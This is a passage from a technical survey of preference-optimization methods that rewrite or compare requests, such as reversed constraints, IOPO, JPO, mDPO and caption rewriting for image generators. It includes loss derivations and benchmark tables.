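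Reversal is a more serious concern when the constraint protects the user. Huang and colleagues' examples include one about medical advice. Suppose a system prompt tells a health assistant to send anyone with chest pain to a doctor, and a response fails to do so. Reversal produces an instruction not to send the user to a doctor, and the failed response is then preferred. This pair doesn't train the model to neglect chest pain when the original instruction is present, but it does train the model to drop the safeguard when a prompt tells it to. That is fine for a word limit, but not for a safeguard that should hold whatever the prompt says. An audit that only checks whether two constraints are opposites would miss this problem, since the reversal can be logically perfect.

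### Describing what the response did

A reversed constraint mentions only what the response failed to do. If a user wants exactly two bullet points and gets three, the reversed request becomes "not exactly two", which allows any other number. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) would instead change the request to ask for three. It first rejects responses with factual errors or unsafe content, then uses a language model to write a new request that describes what the failed response achieved. The failed response is preferred under the new request, and a corrected version is preferred under the original one.

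The researchers compared this with mechanical reversal on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. All the trained models in the table learned from 1,443 ordinary pairs in which a correction was preferred to a failure. Three of them also learned from 282 pairs in which the failure was preferred, under requests written in different ways. In the "mismatched" row, the researchers shuffled the descriptive requests so that each was paired with a response other than the one it was written for.

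| Training | IFBench | IFEval | Multi-IF, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 78.1 | 69.5 |
| Corrections only | 34.4 | 87.4 | 87.2 | 75.8 | 66.1 |
| Plus mismatched requests | 33.2 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 77.4 | 68.3 |
| Plus reversed constraints | 32.6 | 88.6 | 86.9 | 77.9 | 69.3 |
| Plus descriptive requests | 35.5 | 90.3 | 87.9 | 79.2 | 70.5 |

Corrections alone made the later turns of a conversation worse, and reversed constraints undid most of that damage. But reversed constraints left the model slightly below its score before training on IFBench, whose constraints are less familiar. Descriptive requests did better on every measure.

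Mismatched requests achieved about 70% of the repair that reversed constraints did on the third turn, even though they were unrelated to the responses they were paired with. This may be because corrections differ from failures in ways unrelated to the request. For example, training on corrections alone made the model's IFBench answers almost four times as long. Pairs in which the failure is preferred counteract any general preference for corrections, regardless of the request. RPO always includes this balance because each response is preferred once and rejected once. Some of its advantage over DPO may therefore come from the balance rather than from the content of the reversed constraints.

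This was not a replication of RPO, because only 16% of the pairs had reversed constraints and the loss had no margin. The smaller differences may also be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the lead of descriptive requests over corrections alone on IFEval fell from 2.9 points to 1.0.

Another test examined what the models had learned about individual pairs, using 146 new pairs of a failure and its correction. Under the original request, the model trained with mechanically reversed constraints was slightly worse at telling a correction from a failure than the model trained on corrections alone. It ranked the correction higher 95.9% of the time, compared with 99.3%. Under a request that described the failure, it ranked the failure higher 32.9% of the time, compared with 6.8%. Adding 282 duplicates of ordinary pairs left the 6.8% unchanged,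 so the difference didn't come from extra data. The model trained on descriptive requests scored 100% under the original requests and 62.3% under the requests that described the failure, but the latter were of the kind it had trained on, which gave it an advantage.

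## Can two requests be compared for the same response?

Reverse Preference Optimization compares two responses to the same rewritten request. A request-side comparison instead trains the model to treat a single response as a better fit for one request than for another. Its loss is as easy to write down as the DPO loss, but one term that cancels in the DPO derivation no longer cancels.

### The constant that stays

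The DPO derivation expresses the reward of a response as $\beta\, s^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $s^*$ is the log-probability that the best model adds to the response. For one response $y$ under requests $x_1$ and $x_2$, subtraction gives

$$r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y) = \beta\,\big[s^*(x_1,y) - s^*(x_2,y)\big] + \beta\,\big[\log Z(x_1) - \log Z(x_2)\big]$$

$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's own responses, so it is large when that model already does well on the request. The usual shortcut is to drop the second bracket and train on

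$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x_1,y) - s_\theta(x_2,y)\big]\Big)$$

The quantity $\beta s^*$ is the reward minus $\beta \log Z$, so it measures how much better a response is than the reference model's usual answers to the same request. Someone who prefers $x_1$ may only mean that the response is a good answer to $x_1$ and a poor one to $x_2$, but the loss treats the label as a judgement that the response stands out more among answers to $x_1$ than among answers to $x_2$.

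Suppose a reference model uses the word "moon" in 90% of its explanations of tides, whether the user demands the word or bans it. We treat all texts with the word as one response and all texts without it as another. Complying with the request earns a reward of 1, not complying earns 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then $\log Z$ is 0.93 for the demand and 0.16 for the ban. Annotators read each text and choose the request it fits. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that they choose correctly 73% of the time.

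| Model | Uses the word on demand | Avoids the word when banned |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 10% |
| Best model according to the DPO formula | 96% | 23% |
| Model that fits the labels without the $Z$ terms | 73% | 73% |

In the best model, $s^*$ differs between the two requests by 0.22 for texts with the word and by 1.78 for texts without it. The loss without $Z$ is lowest when both differences are 1. Minimizing it therefore makes the model much better at the ban but worse at the demand, which it used to handle well. Some developers might accept that trade, but it isn't optimal under the rewards and the drift penalty. The damage depends on how noisy the labels are. If the annotators never made mistakes, the loss would push the success rates on both requests toward 100%.

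Ordinary preference data can't supply the missing term, because response-side comparisons don't reveal any part of the reward that depends only on the request. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that this part still affects every comparison between requests. A reward model trained only on response-side pairs could rank the answers to each request perfectly and still produce scores that can't be meaningfully compared across requests.

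### Two requests and two responses

The simplest solution is to give both responses the same rewritten request, as Huang and colleagues do, so that $Z$ cancels. In the "moon" example, comparing the two texts separately under each request produces the best model in the table.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO* (Input-Output Preference Optimization), found a way to include request-side comparisons without leaving any $Z$ behind. They take two similar requests and a response written for each. For instance, $x_1$ could ask for an explanation of tides that ends with a question and $x_2$ for one that ends with an exclamation mark, with $y_1$ and $y_2$ as the matching explanations. Training then compares the two matched combinations, as a group, with the two mismatched ones:

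$$\begin{aligned}
&\big[r(x_1,y_1) + r(x_2,y_2)\big] - \big[r(x_1,y_2) + r(x_2,y_1)\big] \\
&\quad= \beta\,\big[s^*(x_1,y_1) + s^*(x_2,y_2) - s^*(x_1,y_2) - s^*(x_2,y_1)\big] \\
&\qquad+ \beta\,\big[\log Z(x_1) + \log Z(x_2) - \log Z(x_1) - \log Z(x_2)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Each request appears once in each group, so the last line is zero. Replacing the best model with the model being trained and applying $-\log\sigma$ gives the IOPO loss.

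The four remaining terms can be grouped as two request-side comparisons, one for each response, or as two ordinary response-side comparisons, one for each request. IOPO therefore contains no comparison that DPO couldn't make with the same data. But IOPO adds the two comparisons before applying $\sigma$, so its loss depends only on their sum.

In the earlier example, the correct total is 2. The best model reaches it with 0.22 and 1.78, but the model that succeeds 73% of the time on both requests also reaches it, with 1 and 1. The four-way comparison therefore doesn't uniquely determine the best model, but separate DPO pairs for each request would.

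On the other hand, a total can be correct even when one of its parts is wrong, and IOPO's data probably contain such cases. The data come from TRACE, a set of 119,345 training instructions with 1 to 15 constraints each, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues built with Qwen2-72B-Instruct. For each instruction and its response, the same model adds, deletes or revises constraints so that the original response no longer complies. It then writes a response to the new instruction, rates it, and keeps it only if it earns full marks.

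Of these three edits, only revising a constraint can make each response fail the other's request. If the edit adds a constraint, a perfect response to the new request also satisfies the original, so a DPO pair that prefers either response for the original request is wrong. The matched group should still be preferred, because the original response fails the new request. If the edit deletes a constraint, the original response also satisfies the new request. The three edits are equally likely, although a final check by the model may remove some of the faulty groups.

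The results cover two models from 2024. The table shows the percentage of responses that met every constraint, both on TRACE's multi-constraint test instructions, where GPT-4o graded the responses, and on IFEval.

| Training | Qwen2-7B, TRACE | Qwen2-7B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 74.3 |
| DPO, with deliberately worsened responses | 67.2 | 52.7 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
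| Response-side comparisons on IOPO's data | 67.1 | 56.7 | 69.0 | 77.9 |
| Request-side comparisons on IOPO's data | 66.7 | 55.1 | 69.6 | 77.3 |
| IOPO | 68.9 | 59.9 | 70.7 | 78.2 |

The third row shows ordinary DPO on IOPO's data, which explains much of the gain on IFEval. For Llama, IOPO leads the standard DPO run by 6.7 points, of which 6.4 come from the data alone. For Qwen, the data account for 4.0 of 7.2 points. A response that is excellent for a slightly different request may make a better rejected example than one that a model deliberately made worse.

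Request-side comparisons alone did almost as well as response-side ones, even though the request-side loss drops the $Z$ terms. This fits the earlier example, in which the distortion shrinks as labels become more reliable. Adding request-side comparisons to response-side ones raised the average over all benchmarks by 1.5 points for Qwen and 1.4 for Llama. IOPO needed twice as much memory as DPO and took 34 hours to train instead of 26.

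Zhang, Yu and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation because it counts $s_\theta(x_1,y_1)$ twice and leaves out $s_\theta(x_2,y_2)$. The constants then no longer cancel, leaving $\log Z(x_1) - \log Z(x_2)$. This version scored only about half a point lower on average, so the constants probably matter little when the two requests differ by about one constraint and the labels are mostly right.

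### Choosing a request for a response

Cheng Xian and colleagues reach the same loss by a different route. For their image generator, they treat the caption as the thing being chosen and the image as given. In general terms, the reward of request $x$ for response $y$ is then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)} + \beta \log Z(y)$$

The constant now depends on the response, so it cancels when two requests compete for the same response. But a generator gives the probability of a response to a request, not the other way round. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

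$$\pi(x \mid y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common the request is, and $\pi(y)$ is the overall probability of the response across all requests. Cheng Xian and colleagues assume that captions come from a fixed dataset, so $p(x)$ is the same for the trained model and the reference model. The reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, s^*(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z(y)$$

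The last two terms depend only on $y$, so they cancel and leave $\beta[s^*(x_1,y) - s^*(x_2,y)]$. This is the same expression that remained after dropping $Z(x)$, but now nothing has been ignored. However, the formula describes a different task, which is recognising which request a response belongs to. The model that scored 73% on both tides requests is the right solution to that task, since each of its texts identifies the correct request with 73% probability.

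Users need the model to produce the response, and for that $\pi(y)$ matters. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose a response starts with a probability of 0.4 under both requests. During training, its probability falls to 0.2 under the right request and to 0.02 under the wrong one. The loss drops from $\log 2 = 0.693$ to

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.4} - \log\tfrac{0.02}{0.4}\Big) = -\log \sigma(\log 10) = 0.095$$

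Training has gone very well by this measure, but a user who makes the right request now gets the response half as often as before. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it would be the same if they had moved to 0.8 and 0.08.

The loss rewards making the response more likely under the right request as much as making it less likely under the wrong one. But the model handles similar requests similarly, so an update that makes the response less likely under the wrong request can easily make it less likely under the right one too. Ordinary DPO has a similar weakness, since the chosen response can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. But DPO also trains the model to avoid the rejected response under the right request. A request-side comparison includes no other response, so it doesn't specify where the lost probability should go.

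Developers can add a term to the loss that depends only on the right request. One option is an anchor, $-\log\sigma(\beta s_\theta(x_1,y) - \delta)$, which penalizes the model when the response's gain in log-probability is too small. Another is the ordinary supervised loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_1)$. The table shows the total loss with each term, using $\delta = 0$ and equal weights.

| | Right request | Wrong request | Comparison alone | With anchor | With supervised loss |
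|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.609 |
| Both fall | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.095 | 1.194 | 1.705 |
| Right one rises | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.095 | 0.501 | 0.318 |

With the anchor, the rise is much better than the fall, but the fall still improves on the starting point. With the supervised loss, the fall is worse than no training. The supervised loss needs a small weight because real responses are hundreds of tokens long, and their log-probabilities are large enough to outweigh the comparison. It also teaches the model to copy the response, including any faults.

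### When part of the request is an image

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested an anchor together with a request-side comparison. They worked with models that answer questions about pictures, so each request is an image and a question. They first trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training without the images. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, which tests whether answers describe things that aren't in the picture. DPO had apparently taught the model which answers sound better, regardless of the image.

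Their method, mDPO, adds a comparison that keeps the question and the chosen answer the same but changes the image. The rejected image is a random crop of the original. mDPO also adds the anchor with $\delta = 0$ and leaves out the $Z$ terms for the two images. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 6.

| Training of Bunny | Score | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
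| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48% |
| mDPO (all three) | 2.96 | 42% |

Adding the anchor to DPO alone raises the score by 0.08, but adding it when the image comparison is also present raises the score by 0.46. This would be expected if comparing images tends to lower the probability of the good answer, but MMHalBench is a small test, so the difference is suggestive at best. On LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model, mDPO's gain was smaller, from 2.19 to 2.39, while DPO alone lowered the score to 2.14.

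The gain on Bunny was largest for questions with a false premise about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. A model has to use the image to detect such a premise. Replacing the crop with a random unrelated image lowered the overall score to 2.81, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute to random images being too easy to reject. But on a separate benchmark, the model mentioned 67% of the objects in the image with mDPO, down from 74% with DPO.

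Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the same problem could arise whenever a request has several parts. With a long instruction that has ten constraints, for example, a model can learn what good answers look like in general without attending to each constraint.

### Comparing answers to different questions

People can also judge which of two responses better answers its own request. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected such judgements and found that they contain information ordinary comparisons miss. One user asked why a dog without fleas was scratching, and the response suggested dry skin and a bath. Another asked for a chili recipe, and the response said that it had no cooking experience. Each response had lost to another answer to its own request, but annotators preferred the one about the dog.

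When both responses had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still had a clear preference 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, annotators did not prefer the winner in 48% of cases, and in 19% they preferred the loser. Winning a comparison against one other response is therefore weak evidence of how good a response is in absolute terms.

To train on these judgements, Bansal and colleagues developed Joint Preference Optimization (JPO). It treats the request and the response as a single text that the model produces, so one constant covers all combinations and cancels. The difference inside the loss becomes

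$$\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x_1,y_1) - s_\theta(x_2,y_2)\big] + \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\right]$$

The second bracket contains the model's probability of writing each request, which creates another way to lower the loss without serving users better. Doubling the probability of the preferred request lowers the loss as much as doubling the probability of its response, but only the second change helps users, because they write their own requests.

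Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to summarize Reddit posts and compared its summaries with the dataset's reference summaries. The model's summaries won 72.9% of the time when it was trained with JPO and 67.7% with DPO. JPO had more training data because it used both kinds of comparison, but it still won 71.9% of the time when trained on half of each, which matched DPO's total. GPT-3.5 both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to write summaries that GPT-3.5 favors.

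For AlpacaEval, a broader test, Bansal and colleagues collected no new judgements. They paired the winning response to one request with the losing response to another and assumed the winner was better, although their own annotators had not supported that assumption in almost half of such cases. JPO still beat DPO by 1.8 percentage points.

*Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds pairs in the same way but gives more weight to pairs whose requests are similar. The weight is proportional to $e^{-d/\tau}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two requests according to a model that turns sentences into vectors, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Yin, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that $Z$ differs between requests but leave it out. They argue that similar requests should have similar values of $Z$, and that pairs with dissimilar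 requests get too little weight for the difference to matter.

With Mistral-7B on a dialogue dataset, weighting all pairs equally gave a win rate of 68.4%, below DPO's 72.3%. Weighting pairs by similarity raised it to 78.5%. This is consistent with the missing constants doing harm, though comparing answers to unrelated questions may be unhelpful for other reasons. The advantage was much smaller in summarization, 50.0% against 48.8%.

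Requests with similar wording can have different values of $Z$. "Explain tides using the word moon" and "Explain tides without using the word moon" are close by most measures of text similarity, yet in the earlier example $\log Z$ was 0.93 for one and 0.16 for the other. Yin and colleagues list the assumption of a constant $Z$ as a limitation and suggest training a network to estimate $Z$.

### Do reward models take the request into account?

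Methods that use a reward model to judge whether a response fits a rewritten request work only if the score depends on the request. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested this on reasoning problems by deleting parts of the input. Deleting the whole question generally changed the scores less than deleting steps of the solution. This suggests the scores may depend only weakly on the request, although a worked solution often restates enough of the problem for a reader to reconstruct it.

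Reward models do better on a stricter test, which replaces the request with a different one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored responses under requests they weren't written for. When the wrong request was chosen at random, a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores fell by 3.4 standard deviations on average, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's fell by 2.8. When the wrong request was related but asked for something else, both models' scores fell by only about 1.8. A rewritten request that differs from the original by a single constraint is probably even harder to distinguish from it.

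*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tries to strengthen the link by training a decoder that connects responses back to their prompts and using it when training the reward model. Like the Bayes derivation, the decoder goes from response to request. One test checks whether the decoder can tell a chosen response from a rewrite that keeps the facts but changes the style.

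A reward model's scores can change sharply when the request is wrong and still not be comparable across requests. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested comparability with small reward models trained on HelpSteer, a set of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30% that a model scored highest, and checked how people had rated them. One version of the model learned only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Another also learned each prompt's average rating, and the responses it selected were rated 0.12 points higher in the larger of two model sizes. However, it was slightly less accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%).

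They also took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This is close to what happens when a loss drops $Z$, because $\beta \log Z(x)$ approaches the reference model's average reward when $\beta$ is large. The subtraction can't change how responses to the same prompt rank, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. So the part of the score that depends on the request contains information about quality. It is less clear whether losing that part harms a model trained on the selected responses, since a preliminary fine-tuning test found no difference.

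## What does rewriting captions teach an image generator?

For an image generator, the request is a caption and the response is a picture. Most generators are diffusion models. In training, a program mixes random noise into a captioned picture, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the network's predictions for the user's caption. If $\epsilon$ is the noise and $y_t$ is the picture $y$ with noise of strength $t$ mixed in, the network's error under caption $x$ is

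$$E_\theta(x,y) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, x, t)\|^2$$

A low error means that the picture is likely under that caption. DPO uses $s_\theta(x,y)$, the log-probability that a response has gained since training began. Computing the exact probability of a picture isn't practical, so Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for these models, replaces $s_\theta(x,y)$ with a multiple of $E_{\text{ref}}(x,y) - E_\theta(x,y)$, the amount by which the error has fallen.

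### Captions that fit the picture

Pictures on the internet often come with text that describes them badly. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), Betker, Goh and colleagues trained a captioning model to replace that text. For one photo of a bathtub, the model replaced an advertisement for a plumbing website with "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". A second version of the model wrote long captions that also covered background, lighting and style. Here the picture is the response and the caption is the request. As in hindsight relabeling, the method changes the request to fit the response, although these pictures were not failed attempts to satisfy an earlier request.

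The team trained three generators on the same pictures, one with the original captions, one with 95% short new captions and one with 95% long new captions. They scored the results with CLIP score, which uses a separate model to rate how well a picture matches a text. Both generators trained with new captions scored slightly higher than the first when tested on original captions, and much higher on long ones. A 95% share of long captions beat 90% and 80%, and a 65% share did so badly that the team dropped it. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3, which it built with this method, on 95% new captions and 5% original ones.

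The original captions are included to keep the generator from depending on patterns in the captioning model's output. If every caption began with "a" or "an", for example, the generator might do badly on prompts that began differently. But a generator trained mostly on long captions works best with long prompts, and users tend to write short ones, so Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand each prompt first. It expanded "A bird scaring a scarecrow" into a description of a large bird swooping down on a scarecrow in tattered clothes in a sunlit field.

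The table shows how often pictures were correct on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts. A version of GPT-4 that can see images judged every picture against the original, unexpanded prompt.

| Generator | Original prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

Expanding requests helped DALL-E 3 at least twice as much as it helped the others. A shift between the requests seen in training and those users write would produce this result, though a stronger generator may also make better use of extra detail. The team changed users' requests to resemble the training data rather than training on more requests like those of users, so GPT-4 fills in details that the user left open, such as the sunlight.

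The generator also picked up the captioning model's faults. The captioning model was unreliable about where objects were and invented species names for plants and birds. DALL-E 3 is likewise unreliable when a prompt uses phrases such as "to the left of" or names a species.

*LeX-Art* (2025) applies the same idea to pictures that contain writing. Its pipeline generates pictures from detailed captions, then revises each caption to match what the generator drew, including text that came out wrong. If the original caption described a shop sign reading "OPEN" but the sign in the picture reads "OPNE", an accurate caption has to include "OPNE". This picture and its revised caption can teach the generator to copy letters from a prompt, but they contain no example of "OPEN".

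### Correcting an editing instruction

An image editor changes a picture according to an instruction. Developers usually generate its training data automatically, and the edited pictures often include changes that weren't in the instruction. *SuperEdit* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) keeps both pictures and corrects the instruction. GPT-4o compares the two pictures for changes in overall layout, individual objects, fine detail and style, then writes an instruction that covers those changes. The training set has 40,000 pairs of pictures from three existing datasets. About 8,800 pairs kept their original instructions because people had already checked them.

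The researchers also trained on deliberately wrong instructions. Even with corrected instructions, an editor might produce the same picture whether the user asks for one cat on the left or two cats on the right. GPT-4o therefore changed one detail in each correct instruction $x$, such as a number, a position or an object, to get a wrong instruction $x'$. Training adds this loss to the ordinary one:

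$$\max\{E_\theta(x,y) - E_\theta(x',y) + m,\; 0\}$$

The margin loss reaches zero once the error under the wrong instruction exceeds the error under the right one by the margin $m$, so training stops pushing the two errors apart. The ordinary loss keeps the error under the right instruction low.

GPT-4o graded the resulting edits on Real-Edit, a benchmark of real photographs:

| Training | Follows the instruction | Leaves the rest alone | Good image quality |
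|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 41% | 53% | 61% |
| Corrected instructions | 62% | 75% | 65% |
| Corrected and wrong instructions | 67% | 77% | 65% |

The large improvement in leaving the rest of the picture unchanged makes sense. Suppose the instruction is to add a hat, but the edited picture also has a new background. An editor trained on the uncorrected pair learns that adding a hat involves changing the background. If the corrected instruction mentions the background, the editor can learn to change it only on request.

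The first two rows may exaggerate the effect of correction. The paper describes the first as training on 300,000 examples from an older dataset, so the two rows differ in their pictures as well as their instructions. Elsewhere it reports that an editor trained on that dataset follows 52% of instructions, not 41%. GPT-4o both wrote the corrections and graded the results. Fifteen human raters compared the final editor with SmartEdit, a model 13 times its size. On a scale from 0 to 5, the final editor scored 3.86 to SmartEdit's 3.06 for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, but only 3.18 to 3.09 for following instructions.

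*Benchmarking and Evolving Reason-Reflect-Rectify for Reflective Visual Generation* (2026) uses a similar pipeline. A model compares a faulty picture with its corrected version and works out a prompt that describes the corrected one. In a separate step, it turns correct captions into slightly wrong ones.

### Four ways to make a caption false

Cheng Xian and colleagues train a generator to prefer a true caption over a false one for the same picture, a method they call Text Preference Optimization. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes the false captions by making one of four kinds of edit. For a picture of three wooden boats beside a pier at dawn, these could be:

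| Kind of edit | What it changes | Possible false caption |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Which objects are present, and how many | Five wooden boats beside a pier at dawn |
| Attribute | Material, texture or style | Three metal boats beside a pier at dawn |
| Spatial | Position, pose or movement | Three wooden boats far from a pier at dawn |
| Context | Background, weather, lighting or setting | Three wooden boats beside a pier at midnight |

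Some of the edited captions may still be true. Gemini is prompted to write a caption that means something different but would produce a picture hard to tell from the original. It may also just add adjectives. If it adds "weathered" to a caption and the boats in the picture do look weathered, training discourages a correct match.

The researchers first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, on about a million captioned pictures. They then trained it on true and false captions for 100,000 of those pictures, using either DPO or KTO, a related method that labels examples as good or bad without pairing them. On PartiPrompts, a set of about 1,600 prompts, the DPO version had a higher CLIP score than the original generator 57.3% of the time, compared with 52.4% for fine-tuning alone. On ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer, the figures were 78.8%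 and 73.8%. Training with false captions added about five points to each win rate.

Another experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of picture pairs in which people chose a favorite. The caption methods trained the generator only on the chosen pictures, with true and false captions. The table shows how often each trained generator beat the original on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. PickScore and HPSv2, like ImageReward, predict human preferences. DSPO is another method that learns from pairs of pictures.

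| Training | CLIP | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen pictures | 61.2 | 70.2 | 84.2 | 76.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 58.8 | 71.6 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 60.0 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 77.0 |
| DSPO | 61.8 | 73.6 | 84.8 | 78.0 |
| DPO with false captions | 62.6 | 70.6 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| KTO with false captions | 63.8 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 74.0 |

The caption methods have the best CLIP scores, but on HPSv2 they are 8 to 13 points behind even plain fine-tuning. This makes sense because a false caption can teach a model about what a picture shows, but not about whether it is attractive. Cheng Xian and colleagues describe their method as free of human annotation, but in this experiment people had chosen the pictures. The first four rows come from a different paper, so small differences mean little.

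The team also left out one kind of edit at a time. Removing content edits lowered the CLIP score of both versions by more than a point, as one would expect if the model learns what prompts mean from these edits. Removing spatial edits improved the KTO version on three of four measures on PartiPrompts, raising its HPSv2 win rate from 70.6% to 72.8%. The researchers suggest this is because "left" and "right" are often ambiguous when a caption doesn't specify the viewpoint. That is plausible, but with 1,600 prompts, differences of a point or two could be chance.

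### When both captions get worse

Without a further change to the loss, Text Preference Optimization made the pictures worse after several hundred training steps. As with any comparison of two requests for one response, the loss depends only on the gap between the two, which here is the gap between the model's errors under the true and false captions. In a diffusion model, the error under the false caption has no upper limit, so the generator can always widen the gap by predicting the noise less accurately for that caption.

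Suppose the error starts at 0.10 under both captions, then rises to 0.12 under the true caption and 0.50 under the false one. The gap grows from 0 to 0.38, so the loss improves greatly, even though the generator has become worse at drawing the picture from its true caption.

Cheng Xian and colleagues solve this by clipping the error under the false caption at a fixed amount above the reference model's error. With a cap of 0.01, the false caption in this example contributes only 0.01 to the gap, which is less than the 0.02 rise in error under the true caption, so the loss is higher than at the start. The loss can still improve when the error under the true caption rises, but only if that error rises by less than the cap.

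Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* that caption comparisons can go badly wrong. They made an edited copy of each picture and a caption for each version, then trained Stable Diffusion XL in several ways. GenEval tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions.

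| Training | GenEval |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Compare two pictures for one caption | 0.530 |
| Compare two captions for the original picture only | 0.047 |
| Compare two captions for each picture | 0.607 |
| The same, with more weight on the edited region | 0.621 |

The generator almost collapsed when training compared captions for only one of the two pictures. Edited captions were always wrong in that run, so the generator could lower its loss by drawing badly whenever a caption looked edited. Edited captions look much like ordinary prompts, so it could end up drawing badly for those too. When both pictures are in the data, every caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other, so this shortcut no longer works. Liu, Peng and colleagues themselves attribute the collapse to a lack of visual guidance. Their loss has no clipping or supervised term, so the experiment doesn't show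 whether either would have prevented the collapse.

Using both pictures gives the same four combinations as Input-Output Preference Optimization (IOPO). But Liu, Peng and colleagues apply $\sigma$ to each picture's comparison separately, which IOPO doesn't do. The partition functions therefore don't cancel, but the results are still good.

### A disliked picture with an accurate caption

When people compare two pictures for the same prompt, the prompt may describe the disliked one poorly. In *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models*, Saeidi, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that this mismatch makes it harder for the network to predict the noise in that picture. Their method gives each picture its own caption, so the loss compares $s_\theta(x_w,y_w)$ with $s_\theta(x_l,y_l)$, which differ in both request and response.

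Three variants were tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with about 17,000 pairs of pictures from Pick-a-Pic. The captioning variant uses a vision model, LLaVA, to describe each picture. The perturbation variant keeps the user's prompt for the preferred picture and uses a paraphrasing model to alter it for the disliked one. The hybrid variant alters LLaVA's caption of the disliked picture.

| Training | Caption of preferred picture | Caption of disliked picture | GenEval |
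|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.4775 |
| Diffusion-DPO | User's prompt | User's prompt | 0.4857 |
| Diffusion-DPO with new captions | LLaVA's caption | Same caption | 0.4958 |
| Perturbation | User's prompt | Altered prompt | 0.4906 |
| Captioning | LLaVA's caption | LLaVA's own caption for it | 0.4971 |
| Hybrid | LLaVA's caption | Altered caption | 0.5100 |

New captions alone account for about 40% of the hybrid's gain over Diffusion-DPO. Giving the disliked picture its own caption adds almost nothing, and altering that caption adds the rest. Caption length doesn't seem to explain the gain. LLaVA's captions were twice as long as users' prompts (32 tokens against 16), but Diffusion-DPO scored 0.4960 with captions of only 8 tokens from another vision model, Emu2.

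The gain is also small compared with the effect of other settings. When only $\beta$, the strength of the drift penalty, was changed, the hybrid's score ranged from 0.4900 to 0.5208 with no clear pattern. Nearly all of the hybrid's improvement over the untrained generator came from counting, where accuracy rose from 35% to 54%. Accuracy on object position fell from an already low 9% to 5% with the hybrid and 2% with captioning. It also fell to 4% with Diffusion-DPO, so the new captions are not the only cause.

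Saeidi and colleagues propose that a greater difference between the captions helps up to a point and then hurts. The hybrid's GenEval scores fit this, at 0.5060 for weak alterations, 0.5100 for medium and 0.4993 for strong. But when they gave the disliked picture an altered version of the preferred picture's caption, the strongest alteration scored highest, at 0.5110.

A more basic problem with the captioning variant is that it can discourage images that match their captions. Suppose a user asks for a red bicycle, prefers a picture of one, and rejects a picture of a blue bicycle. Diffusion-DPO correctly discourages the blue bicycle as a response to "a red bicycle", but the captioning variant discourages it as a response to "a blue bicycle", which is what it shows. If the rejected picture is instead a blurry red bicycle, both pictures are captioned "a red bicycle", and training sensibly discourages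 the blur. Human preference data include both kinds of rejection, and the method treats them alike.

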